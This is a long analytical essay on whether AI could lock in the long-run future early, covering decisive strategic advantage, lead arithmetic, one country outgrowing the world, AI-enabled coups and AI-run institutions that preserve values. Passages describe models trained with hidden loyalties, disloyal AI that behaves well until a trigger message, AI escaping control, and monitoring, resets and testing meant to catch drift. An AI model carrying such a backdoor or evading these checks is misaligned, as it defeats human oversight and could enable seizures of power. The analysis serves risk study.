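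The multipolar argument needs a reason to expect the rivalry to last. Karnofsky suggests that a few months' lead in automating science could amount to a lead of several centuries in technology, which would end the competition, and rivals might also find ways to freeze their positions without a winner. He also points out that a society that rejects lock-in can change its mind in any later year, whereas a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to make it permanent.

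### What a one-third fall in variance would leave undecided

MacAskill argues that lasting effects are likely and could come soon. But in his Forethought essay, he expects the variance in the future's value to fall by one-third this century, which would still leave most of the future open. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. It is the average of their squared distances from that average, weighted by how likely each value is.

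To see what a fall of a third would mean, suppose the long-run future will be worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds. The average is 50 and each outcome is 50 away from it, so the variance is 2,500. A fall of a third would leave about 1,667. MacAskill doesn't use this example, and the real future has far more than two possible values, but the example puts numbers on the two possible readings of his estimate.

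| What happens this century | Chance of the good future, as seen in 2100 | Average variance left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is settled | 50% | 2,500 |
| The odds shift part of the way in every case | 79% or 21% | 1,667 |
| There is a one-in-three chance that everything is settled | 100% or 0% if settled, 50% if not | 1,667 |
| Everything is settled | 100% or 0% | 0 |

If the odds shift only part of the way toward certainty, people in 2100 will know which outcome is more likely, but the other will still have about a one in five chance. Safety work that raises the chance of the good future by one percentage point will be worth as much then as it is now. The only reason to expect less from safety work is that a percentage point may be harder to gain.

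If there is a one-in-three chance that the arrival of transformative AI settles everything, later work loses a third of its expected value, because it is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise. That loss is serious and a good reason to do some work earlier, but it doesn't show that post-arrival work will make little difference.

MacAskill's figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because variance measures what is still uncertain, and some of that may be beyond anyone's control. Human extinction is the clearest example. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. If no species on Earth did, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos. Those civilisations might turn out wonderful or terrible, so extinction could leave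 a lot of variance in the value of the future but no humans to influence it. Similarly, a dictator's undecided plans would count as unresolved variance even if nobody else could affect them.

The timing is also uncertain. His estimate covers the period to the end of the century, whereas the objection concerns the years just after arrival. MacAskill thinks explosive progress could carry society through many of the relevant technologies within years or decades, and that the future could go "quite suddenly" from being highly open to having a clear trajectory. Most of the fall could therefore come early, but the estimate doesn't distinguish that from a fall in the 2090s.

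He also says that most of the reduction comes from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from humans. Extinction and AI takeover must then account for less than a sixth of the total variance. The rest of the reduction comes from events such as one group gaining control of the world or the first settlers claiming distant star systems. On these figures, a foundation that worked only on keeping AI systems under human control would miss the causes of more than half of the reduction expected this century.

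All of this rests on one philosopher's judgement. MacAskill gives no calculation for the one-third figure and says he isn't confident that the events he describes will happen. His view is still useful evidence because he has thought about lock-in at length and argues that it is a serious prospect, yet he doesn't expect most of the future's value to be settled by 2100. A defender of the objection can accept his figure and reply that safety workers could lose their influence much faster than the variance falls, since the remaining uncertainty may depend on a few rulers who no longer listen to anyone.

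### The dangers of a future that stays open

An open future can still go badly, so safety work still matters after transformative AI arrives. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argues this in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, a 2022 post. He points out that even if the first developers align their systems perfectly, someone else may build a dangerous one the next year, so AI safety isn't something to be solved once, as people often imply when they speak of finding "a solution". He argues that for AI to go well, the period of acute risk must eventually end, and that this requires a particular kind of regime, meaning whatever people, institutions or AI systems control transformative AI.

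Such a regime has to be exclusive, keeping the technology from people who would cause a catastrophe, and benevolent, trying to secure a good future instead of its own short-term gain. It also has to be stable enough to avoid being overthrown or corrupted, and it has to succeed at alignment. He adds that resilience, the ability to survive disasters, is very useful when the other protections fail.

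Casper thinks exclusivity, benevolence and stability may each be hard to achieve. On exclusivity, he notes that five groups, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, released similar image or video generators between April and November 2022. Developers that close together would struggle to shut one another out, and some of the ways to do it, such as espionage, are illegal. On benevolence, he points out that fossil fuel companies have long sold a product that endangers the planet, and that most billionaires don't become altruists once they have more than they could ever need. His most encouraging example of stability is the Republic of Venice, which he calls the longest-lasting continuous government in history, but it changed a good deal over its 1,100 years.

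A well-aligned AI system can still be very dangerous in the wrong hands. In the comments, Casper gives the example of a terrorist whose system faithfully pursues the terrorist's goals. He therefore wants more people to work on making unsafe AI harder to build, through regulators and audits for example, and on responding when something goes wrong. This work falls to the foundation's auditors and negotiators as much as to its alignment researchers, and according to Casper it remains necessary until the regime exists.

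A commenter doubted that this was an AI problem, arguing that if new technologies keep making destruction easier, the world needs better government in general, and a community focused on AI may be the wrong group to provide it. The commenter added that after alignment is solved, an unknown amount of time would pass before the next danger, and politics might change a lot in that time. Casper answered that many of the useful measures are specific to AI, but did not say whether most are. Either way, important governance work would remain after transformative AI arrives, and the disagreement is about who should do it.

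Casper thinks an exclusive, stable regime intent on locking in a good future would end the danger, but Hanson would see a central power of that kind as a likely cause of lock-in. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest a way to reduce the danger without such a regime. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that rivals can match the most advanced AI within months, so trying to keep it in a few hands would need ever harsher controls and could fail after one technical breakthrough. They would rather strengthen many separate defences, for example by paying experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. If these defences kept the risk low enough, the long-run future might stay open without an exclusive regime, though people would have to keep improving them as attacks improved.

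The best reply to Casper is that the danger he describes also limits how long later work can go on. If the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is 1 per cent each year after arrival, the world has about a 61 per cent chance of avoiding one for 50 years. At 5 per cent a year, that chance is only 8 per cent, so a programme that needed 50 years would probably be too late even if nobody ever took over the world. The foundation's treaty takes effect five years after arrival, and would have a 77 per cent chance of starting in time even at the higher rate.

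## Whether an early lead becomes a decisive advantage

Many people who expect early lock-in imagine a single winner with a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for the position of a project whose technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project in that position might still be too cautious or too decent to try.

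Bostrom's forecast depends mostly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish the transition before the second begins it. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it together and none will have an overwhelming lead. A transition of intermediate length could produce either outcome. Bostrom also looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites, and found that the second country was between one and 60 months behind. Gaps like these would be long enough for the first project to finish alone if the transition took weeks, but would hardly matter if it took decades.

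Two projects that start close together can also end up far apart in capability if AI speeds up its own development. Bostrom imagines a transition that takes a year, with one project six months ahead of its rival. For the first nine months, people do most of the work of improving the AI. The AI then takes over most of that work and needs only three more months to become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost every mental task. The leader finishes three months before its rival's AI takes over. Bostrom also thought an AI system could keep secrets better than a company, because its parts wouldn't take bribes or leave for a competitor.

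In a reply included in Katja Grace's reading-group notes *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project with 100 billion dollars would need a gain of about 100-fold.

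A member of the reading group objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the whole world if it can overpower the world's armies. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the billion-dollar team smaller than those armies. But he described one way a small company could win. If AI research suddenly became worth far more than anything else, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then hold 90 per cent of them. He thought this could happen only if it surprised everybody, and that clearer communication about AI progress would make it much less likely.

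### How much a head start is worth

Suppose two projects improve in exactly the same way, but one started earlier. AI capability has no agreed unit, so here it means the amount of useful research a project's AI systems can do in a day. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D), where L/D is the number of doublings that fit into the lead.

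| Doubling time (D) | Doublings in a four-month lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | one third | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 1 month | 4 | 16 times |
| Half a month | 8 | 256 times |

As long as the doubling time stays constant, the leader's relative advantage does too, even if both projects become a thousand times more capable.

This changes if each doubling is faster than the last, which could happen in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose the first doubling takes eight months, the next four, then two, then one, and so on. The follower starts four months late and goes through the same stages. Progress can't accelerate forever, so suppose both projects reach a limit at 64 times their starting capability.

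| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 14 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 15 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |
| 15.75 | 64 | 3.8 | 17 times |
| 18 | 64 | 8 | 8 times |
| 19 | 64 | 16 | 4 times |
| 19.75 | 64 | 64 | none |

The leader's advantage at any time equals its own growth over the previous four months. As doubling times shorten, more doublings fit into those four months, so the advantage grows even though the follower stays four months behind. Once the leader reaches the limit, the follower catches up. In this example, the leader is at least four times as capable for a little over four months, about as long as its original head start. It would have to turn its lead into a more lasting advantage within that time.

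*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a dominance doctrine. Its supporters think that once AI does most of the work of AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow, so that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. Under the formula, they have to assume that each doubling is faster than the last until the leader wins, and that the follower stays the same number of months behind throughout.

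### Why a lead may shrink as progress speeds up

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He borrowed Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 could have defeated all the countries of 1910 combined. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be decisive when everything moves 10 to 100 times as fast.

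Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo imagined the top AI companies keeping their discoveries secret while using everything others publish. The leader would have the most private discoveries and so would advance fastest, even though the rest of the world together discovered more. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of transition.

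He later found a serious mistake in this. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a company is 100 ideas ahead and its rival discovers 100 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the company about five weeks ahead.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind, just as L stays constant in the formula. This holds only if each project depends entirely on its own discoveries. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

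Faster progress may not increase the leader's advantage. If capabilities double every four months, a four-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the lead shrinks to 12 days, the doubling time is also 12 days, so the leader is still ahead by the same factor. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a transition would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

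He still thought one corporation would probably get a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years. He also expected spying and leaks to speed up less than AI research, but was unsure whether the difference would be enough to preserve a lead.

How much the leader learns from its private work therefore matters as much as how fast AI improves, and governments can affect it. A rule that made companies share their methods would shorten leads, but it would also help reckless developers. The foundation's auditors might be able to inspect the leading company's work without publishing it. A government would then know how large the lead was, but would still have to make the harder decision of how to respond.

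### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country could also become dominant without attacking anyone, by growing faster than everybody else. Tom Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative and tentative. He sets aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and when they all grow at the same rate, their shares of the world economy stay the same. Davidson thinks AGI could break this pattern. A country could use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got larger. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

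In his simplest model, an economy that starts with output Y₀ has output Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) after time t, where k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so the larger economy always grows faster. If the world has two trading blocs, with 60 and 40 per cent of output, the model eventually predicts infinite output for the larger one. That can't happen, but the approach to that date shows how fast the shares diverge. Halfway there, the larger bloc has 67 per cent of the world's output. Its share reaches 86 per cent when nine tenths of the time has passed and 98 per cent at ninety-nine hundredths. By then the smaller bloc has almost tripled its output, but its share has fallen to 2 per cent.

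The United States has about 25 per cent of world output. If it cut itself off, the other 75 per cent could trade together and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half the world economy to outgrow the rest this way. Davidson thinks a leader in AI could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25 per cent share can't rise eightfold, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have 73 per cent, close to his figure of about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

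No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with most of the world economy would keep its share, and fast growth would soon make up the loss. Recovery would take about 19 months if output doubled every year, or 11 days if it doubled every week.

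Davidson finds copying a more convincing obstacle to a decisive advantage. China and Japan caught up quickly in the twentieth century by adopting technology that others had developed. To prevent other countries from copying American technology, the American government would have to stop its companies from selling services and machines that foreigners could learn from. Those companies would lose a lot of money and might lose customers to China. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American companies might well profit from AI systems that tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, but the robots would be in Germany.

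Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Members of such a coalition would have a reason to hesitate, because if 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might reassure them, and a single country would have less to fear because its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

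A country might make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, where most of the Sun's energy goes. Only about a billionth of it reaches the Earth. Suppose better technology gives one country 90 per cent of world output for a while. Other countries would catch up in technology once the leader ran out of things to discover. But if the leader had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, the others would still be far poorer. It is unclear whether a country could claim a share of those resources much larger than its share of the world economy.

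A single company would find it much harder to turn an early lead into a decisive advantage. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months. But he expected doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. He later added that the company's chances were better than he had thought, because an intelligence explosion in software might make its AI much more capable before it started building.

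This argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody uses force. If a bloc needs years to outgrow the rest of the world, and has to restrict trade to do it, other countries will have plenty of warning. Some of them have nuclear weapons. They could threaten the bloc or bargain with it while they were still strong enough to be taken seriously, and the foundation's negotiators could take part in those talks.

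### Why greater capability may not bring control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first country to build AGI could dominate the others. Suppose AI capability comes in numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Reaching a level first would then be worth little unless the rivals were far behind.

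Military power also depends on having enough weapons, and factories grow more slowly than software improves. With a one-month doubling time, a four-month lead in AI research becomes a 16-fold advantage. If factories and robots take a year to double, as Davidson expected soon after AGI, the same lead gives only 26 per cent more of them. Better designs could make each weapon far more effective, but the leader has to build and test them, and a rival four months behind may still have the larger army.

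Nuclear weapons make conquest even harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner claims in *The free world must prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. According to Amadori and colleagues, he thinks this advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents, partly because robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That defence would depend on industrial growth, which is the slower kind.

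A country might instead try to destroy its rival's weapons before the rival could launch them. Introducing a podcast episode on AI and nuclear deterrence, Rodriguez reports her guests' view that AI may improve the chances of such a strike succeeding, but that near-certainty would remain extremely hard to reach. Nobody can test a first strike on the real target. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. A cyberattack on the networks that connect leaders to their weapons might be more promising. Even a strike that is 95 per cent effective would be an enormous gamble. That figure could mean that a rival with 1,000 warheads would have 50 left, or that the strike has a 5 per cent chance of failing completely and exposing the attacker to full retaliation.

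Rivals can also shorten the lead by stealing the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at the second or third of five security levels. Only the fifth would stop a top-priority operation by a powerful state. Thieves who copied a finished model would skip most of the work of developing it. If they needed a month to steal each new model and get it running, the leader would never be more than a month ahead. A month's lead would make the leader's AI 1.2 times as capable as the thieves' if capability doubled every four months, and twice as capable if it doubled every month. The thieves would still need enough chips to run the model at the same scale as the leader, and enough skill to improve it.

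A country that fears defeat could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and a four-month delay would erase a four-month lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes turning this threat into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. No state would try to build superintelligence if each expected its rivals to disable the project, first by secret sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by physical attack.

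Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats could work, but only for a time. Better algorithms and chips would gradually make huge data centres unnecessary, and smaller ones are harder to find and hit. Better defences against hackers could also leave missiles as the only credible threat, and a government might then attack because it wrongly suspected a secret project. If deterrence held for five years, it could delay the dangerous stage from year five to year ten and give the foundation's treaty a chance to take effect before then.

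Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that a country has a decisive advantage only if it keeps control of its AI, and that a very rapid intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but a weak reply to the early lock-in objection, because an AI system that escaped its makers' control could itself settle the future.

They model the decision to race as a game between two countries, using scores that only rank the outcomes. On the view they oppose, a country scores 4 if it races alone and 3 if both hold back, so it does better by racing when its rival holds back. They lower the 4 to 3 because the decisive advantage may never come, and they lower the score when both countries race from 2 to 1 because of the danger. A country then scores 3 whether or not it races against a rival that holds back, but against a rival that races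 it still scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never the worse choice. The case against racing therefore depends on their further argument that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it didn't turn this large lead into control. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about what the United States could have done. One suggested that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

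If the first reader is right, the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it, whereas the second reader's view implies that even a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon did not give it one. The early lock-in argument fails in both cases, though at different steps. But we can't infer from one example how the next leader would behave, especially one who believed that a rival would soon have the same power and might show less restraint.

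### Taking over a country from inside

A group that wants to dominate the world could start by taking over a government instead of defeating foreign armies. Christiano agreed with Kokotajlo that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He thought a corporation might take over the American government through lobbying and activism improved by AI, along with some underhand methods, rather than go to war with it. He usually assumed that AI systems would already have taken over the corporation.

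Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to superintelligence. That would remove the danger of a company becoming more powerful than the state, but it would give the most capable AI to whoever controlled the government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about the danger of a small group using AI to take over.

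AI could make a coup easier by reducing the number of people who have to cooperate. A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs soldiers to obey, officials to carry on working and engineers to keep the power on. Many of them may refuse, and that risk discourages the attempt. If AI systems did most of those jobs and obeyed the president alone, very few people would be left who could refuse. The plotters would only need control of the AI systems their own country already depends on, whether or not those systems were better than other countries'.

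A developer could also train a model to appear lawful while secretly serving one person. Government offices might then install it without knowing, and every copy would have the same hidden loyalty. All the copies could change sides at once because of how the developer trained the model years earlier, a risk that armies have never faced with human officers.

A successful coup wouldn't settle the long-run future by itself, because the rest of the world would still be free, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to settling it. Davidson doubts that the United States would make a coordinated effort to outgrow everyone else, because its companies compete to sell abroad and many of its citizens would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. A small group in control of the government and the economy could ignore both the companies' interests and the citizens' objections. Such a group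 might also want world dominance more than an elected government would.

The foundation could address this before transformative AI arrives by having its auditors test models for hidden loyalties, check that military systems refuse illegal orders, and insist that several institutions share control of the most capable AI. All of this is far easier while the people the auditors inspect still need other people's help to stay in power.

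### Why past leads may be a poor guide

The available evidence supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that leads in AI are usually short. Davidson gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. He thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph that showed its performance improving as it used more computing power to work out its answers. In 2019 Kokotajlo guessed that a leading project might typically be about a year ahead.

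A short lead is reassuring only while progress is slow enough. Suppose that for years the leading company has been four months ahead of its nearest rival, and capability has doubled every four months. The leader has then never been more than twice as capable as the rival. If AI research sped up until capability doubled every month, and the rival stayed four months behind, the leader would become 16 times as capable. The record of past leads would look the same whether or not such a speed-up was coming.

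Leaks may become rarer too. In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a reader argued that once AI systems do the research, no human will know the important secrets or be able to join the team as a spy. The reader thought it would be much easier to prevent leaks by AI systems than by a whole industry of people. Cyberattacks would also become harder against an opponent with more advanced AI. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it were years, or perhaps only months, ahead and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo.

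Kokotajlo recalls that during the Industrial Revolution, England passed laws to keep its new machines and methods from spreading, but spies and entrepreneurs took them abroad anyway. He thinks a single AI project would leak far less than a whole economy. But even a secretive project would have to earn money or find funding, and competitors could study any product it sold. Unlike a cotton mill, its AI would also be stored as computer files, which a successful thief could copy in full.

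Public evidence may also become less informative, because comparisons between companies mostly use the models they release. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition and keep their discoveries to themselves. If one of them stopped releasing its best systems and used them only for its own research, its rivals would seem to be catching up even as its lead grew.

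## Whether AI could make values and institutions permanent

Even a country that dominated the world might lose its power or change its aims within a few generations. The early lock-in objection therefore needs a reason to expect AI to make power or values last. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed one in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that if AGI exists, people could store a detailed record of almost any values for millions of years, and could build institutions out of AI systems that would keep pursuing those values. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions.

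### Storing values and acting on them

Written constitutions preserve values poorly because they record so little. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never saw. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind instead. This could be an emulation (a working computer copy of a human brain) or an AI system that has discussed hard cases at length with the institution's founders. Later generations could ask it about situations the founders never considered. Founders could use this method to preserve very different aims, such as democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, or reverence for a particular religion.

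Hardware sometimes corrupts files, but engineers know how to correct such errors. The simplest way is to keep several copies and, wherever they differ, use the version that most of them share. The same method protects calculations: several machines do each step and pass the most common result on to the next. Longer calculations need more machines for each step, but going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the number. A meteorite that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the institution would also keep copies in many places and replace any that it lost.

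The institution also needs AI systems that act on the stored values, so somebody has to solve alignment. Finnveden and colleagues think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough, because the systems wouldn't have to be more capable than people or match the founders' values perfectly. An institution that already ruled the world could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years studying each one. Founders might also prefer an AI system that shares most of their values to a long line of human successors who each share a little less than the last.

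This is awkward for the foundation. If its doctoral students find a method that makes AI systems pursue whatever goals their makers choose, they will remove one of the main dangers of AI but also one of the main obstacles to lock-in, because the same method would help a government that wants to make its own goals permanent.

### How an institution could stop its values drifting

Error correction keeps a file the same, but an AI system has to learn as it works, and learning changes it. If designers could keep its goals in a separate part of the system, learning might not change them. Hanson doubts that AI will work this way, and Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on such a separation. People seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI systems do too, experience might sometimes shift their goals. The institution would then need methods that work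 even when the goals of some of its systems change.

Suppose a constitution gives every adult one vote, and 300 years later people can copy their own minds. Someone has to decide whether each copy gets a vote. The AI systems that run the elections have learned a lot since the constitution was written, and their view may have changed. The institution therefore restarts the original system from storage and asks it. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

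The restarted original can't have drifted, but it has no knowledge of mind-copying, and its answer may depend on how someone explains the idea. So the institution restarts several originals, gives them the facts in different orders, and has them discuss the case. If they still can't agree, the institution can choose a clearly safe option, even if it isn't the best, and avoid similar questions in future.

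Routine work needs protection that uses fewer resources. If a system's job doesn't require a long memory, the institution can reset it frequently to a tested state, leaving it little time to drift. A system that needs long experience, such as one doing research, can work under supervisors that know less about the subject but can stop it from doing anything catastrophic. Testers can also place copies of a system in simulated crises to see whether they stay loyal.

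Testers can't simulate some situations. A disloyal system could behave well until it received a message containing the answer to a mathematical problem that the testers can't solve. The institution would have to supervise the system closely whenever such a message appeared, or learn to read the system's goals from its internal workings. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to fund the work could develop AI whose goals it could read this way.

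Majority votes can deal with random drift. Suppose each copy of a system has a 1 per cent chance of getting a decision wrong, and the copies fail independently. A majority of three is wrong if exactly two copies fail (probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99) or all three fail (probability 0.01³), which together is about 0.03 per cent of the time. A majority of five is wrong about 0.001 per cent of the time.

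The table shows the average time before an institution that votes once a day gets a wrong result. The last column adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that something misleads every copy in the same way.

| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong majority if errors are independent | Average wait for a wrong vote | Average wait with the added shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 days | 91 days |
| 3 | 0.03% | 9 years | 2.1 years |
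| 5 | 0.001% | 278 years | 2.7 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 8,000 years | 2.7 years |
| 11 | 0.00000004% | 6 million years | 2.7 years |

If errors are independent, each extra pair of copies makes the wait about 30 times as long. With the shared error, the wait never gets much beyond 2.7 years, no matter how many copies vote.

Today's language models share many of their errors. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula by which N voters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ count as about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different models. At that correlation, 30 answers count as only 1.65 independent ones.

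A majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which is a bad sign for an institution that relies on copies of one very good system.

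Voting helps when attempts go wrong in different places. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a case in which voting raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. All these results concern factual and arithmetic mistakes, and changes in goals might vary more or less across copies of an AI system than these mistakes do.

Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting only to correct drift that is effectively random. To catch drift that systems share, they rely mainly on comparing experienced systems with less experienced ones. This works if the original systems object to what later systems have come to believe. It fails if the originals would also be persuaded by the argument that changed the later systems' beliefs, since someone has to explain the new situation to them before asking for their judgement. The comparison also would not reveal a flaw that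 the originals had from the start.

A very cautious institution could try to prevent new situations from arising. It could stop people from doing philosophy, and then halt technological progress. Its systems would have little left to learn, so they would be unlikely to drift. But if the institution halted progress too early, it might never be able to leave Earth.

### Protecting it from disasters and enemies

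Outside events could still destroy an institution with stable values. Ord estimated the risk that a natural disaster would wipe out humanity or permanently end civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same, the chance of surviving a million years would be about 37 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution run by AI would be much more likely to survive. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks the sunlight that crops need. AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust settled, and no natural disease could infect them.

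Finnveden and colleagues assess the danger that people would pose to an institution that already dominates the world. Loyal AI systems would do every essential job, so nobody could bring the institution down by going on strike. It could also assign an AI system to watch each person. They roughly estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $87,600 a year to watch one person round the clock. Computing prices have fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Another decade like that would cut the annual cost to roughly $300 to $15,000.

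They doubt that the institution would need to go so far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. They are most uncertain about computer security. If one system runs the world's army and police, a single successful hack might do damage that would be impossible in a world with many separate governments. Aliens might also be a threat, but probably not for billions of years.

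They consider their arguments about storage and disruption solid. They know of no convincing objection to their arguments about alignment and drift, but they are less certain of these because they can't show that they have identified every way values might change. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, where it could stop developing. Leaving aliens aside, they think a stable society could more likely than not last a trillion years, and that the arguments support at least a 20 per cent chance that this is feasible.

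These are estimates of whether lock-in is feasible. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that a trillion-year society is feasible, and a 10 per cent chance that someone with enough power would build one if they could, the chance that it will happen is 5 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone would be to build one, and they leave open whether the technology would be ready as soon as AGI exists.

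Others have roughly estimated the chance of one bad form of lock-in, lasting totalitarianism. In a 2008 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Neither figure covers democratic or benevolent forms of lock-in, so the total chance of lock-in could be higher.

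### Why governments have fallen, and what AI might change

No government has lasted anything close to a million years, which seems to be evidence against the idea that AI could make values and institutions permanent. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the main causes of past instability might disappear.

| Cause of instability | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Invasion and outside influence | The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war | A world government, or one power that dominates the rest |
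| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the ideology of communist states | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI systems in place of human leaders |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Running out of major inventions, or a lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems in the army and police |

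The causes also reinforce one another. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), Caplan argued that a totalitarian state can last only if it chooses reliable successors. But as long as freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and leaders who see how other people live may lose faith in their own system. A world government would leave no freer countries for comparison, and AI leaders that didn't age would not need successors.

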